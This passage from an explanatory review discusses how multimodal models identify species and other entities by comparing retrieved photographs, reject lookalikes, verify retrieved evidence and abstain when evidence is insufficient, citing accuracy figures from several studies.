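| Group | Chosen from names | Encoder's closest match | Chosen by comparing photographs | Detecting a missing species |
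|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungi | 8.2% | 30.2% | 38.1% | 0.69 |
| Moths and butterflies | 8.5% | 16.3% | 32.6% | 0.65 |
| Birds | 20.4% | 25.0% | 38.7% | 0.65 |
| Plants | 14.5% | 32.5% | 42.6% | 0.64 |

Comparing photographs doubled the encoder's accuracy on moths and butterflies. The true species was among the candidates for 71.5% of those photographs, so the model chose it in almost half of the cases where it was available. A model can therefore often match two pictures of something it cannot name.

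A store of text gives a model little help in rejecting a lookalike, which depends on having a photograph to compare. When the model saw only the names of four candidate fungi, it chose correctly 22.6% of the time. Adding their Wikipedia descriptions raised this to 26.4%, and using photographs instead of descriptions raised it to 34.2%. Some newer systems can search for images themselves. In *ModalSearcher* (2026), removing the ability to find images with a text query lowered accuracy on one benchmark by 9.2 points.

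The last column supports the objection. Choosing the best of several candidates is easier than deciding that none of them is right, which a system must be able to do in order to decline. The imperfect filter in the invented example would score about 0.8 or more on this measure. The model came close to that on two sets of more familiar birds (0.81 and 0.76), but not on the species it rarely recognized.

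Other results also suggest that models that recognize more things are better at checking what they retrieve. Xia and colleagues had models judge whether a retrieved picture showed the same thing as the user's photograph. The check improved final answers by about 10% with GPT-4o, which could name about 40% of the things in question. The gain was about 2% with a version of Llama trained for the task, and Llama could name only about 20%. But GPT-4o is a stronger model in general, so its better recognition may not be the reason for its larger gain.

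A check may also come too late to correct an earlier mistake. *GraphSeer* (2026) identifies what a photograph shows, recalls a related entity and checks candidates against stored facts. This corrected some errors, but not those where the system had already linked the photograph to a lookalike, because it then tested the candidates against the lookalike.

Models also do not readily decline to answer when the evidence conflicts. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) found that models abstained when a picture or text was missing, but tried to reconcile evidence that was degraded or contradictory. An article about a lookalike falls into the second group. The researchers conclude that models need training in abstention rather than better prompts.

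That training needs the right examples. *Detecting Multimodal Situations with Insufficient Context and Abstaining from Baseless Predictions* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for questions that a picture alone cannot answer, such as why a boat is messy. The paper labels a question as lacking context if one model answered it correctly and confidently with extra context, while another model without that context answered incorrectly and with low confidence. This rule leaves out confident mistakes, which are common with unfamiliar concepts, so a detector for those mistakes would need different labels.

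Evidence that does not depend on visual recognition can help. Ding and colleagues combined the photograph comparison with how often people had photographed each species near the same place. If two moth species score 0.6 and 0.5 on appearance, but the second has been photographed ten times as often nearby, multiplying the two kinds of evidence favors the second. Adding location raised accuracy from 32.6% to 44.9% for moths and butterflies and from 38.1% to 46.2% for fungi.

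The harm from choosing a lookalike also depends on the question. On a set of 200 bird species, the system identified about 69% of the birds by comparing photographs, but it answered questions about diet, habitat and similar facts correctly up to 89.5% of the time. Similar species often share such traits, so a wrong identification can still lead to a right answer. Two palaces are much less likely to share a construction date, so mistaking one for the other would probably lead to a wrong answer.

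These tests all used pictures. Comparing two recordings might also help a model that cannot name a hurdy-gurdy, but the checks in VAT-KG and M³KG-RAG compare clips with words instead.
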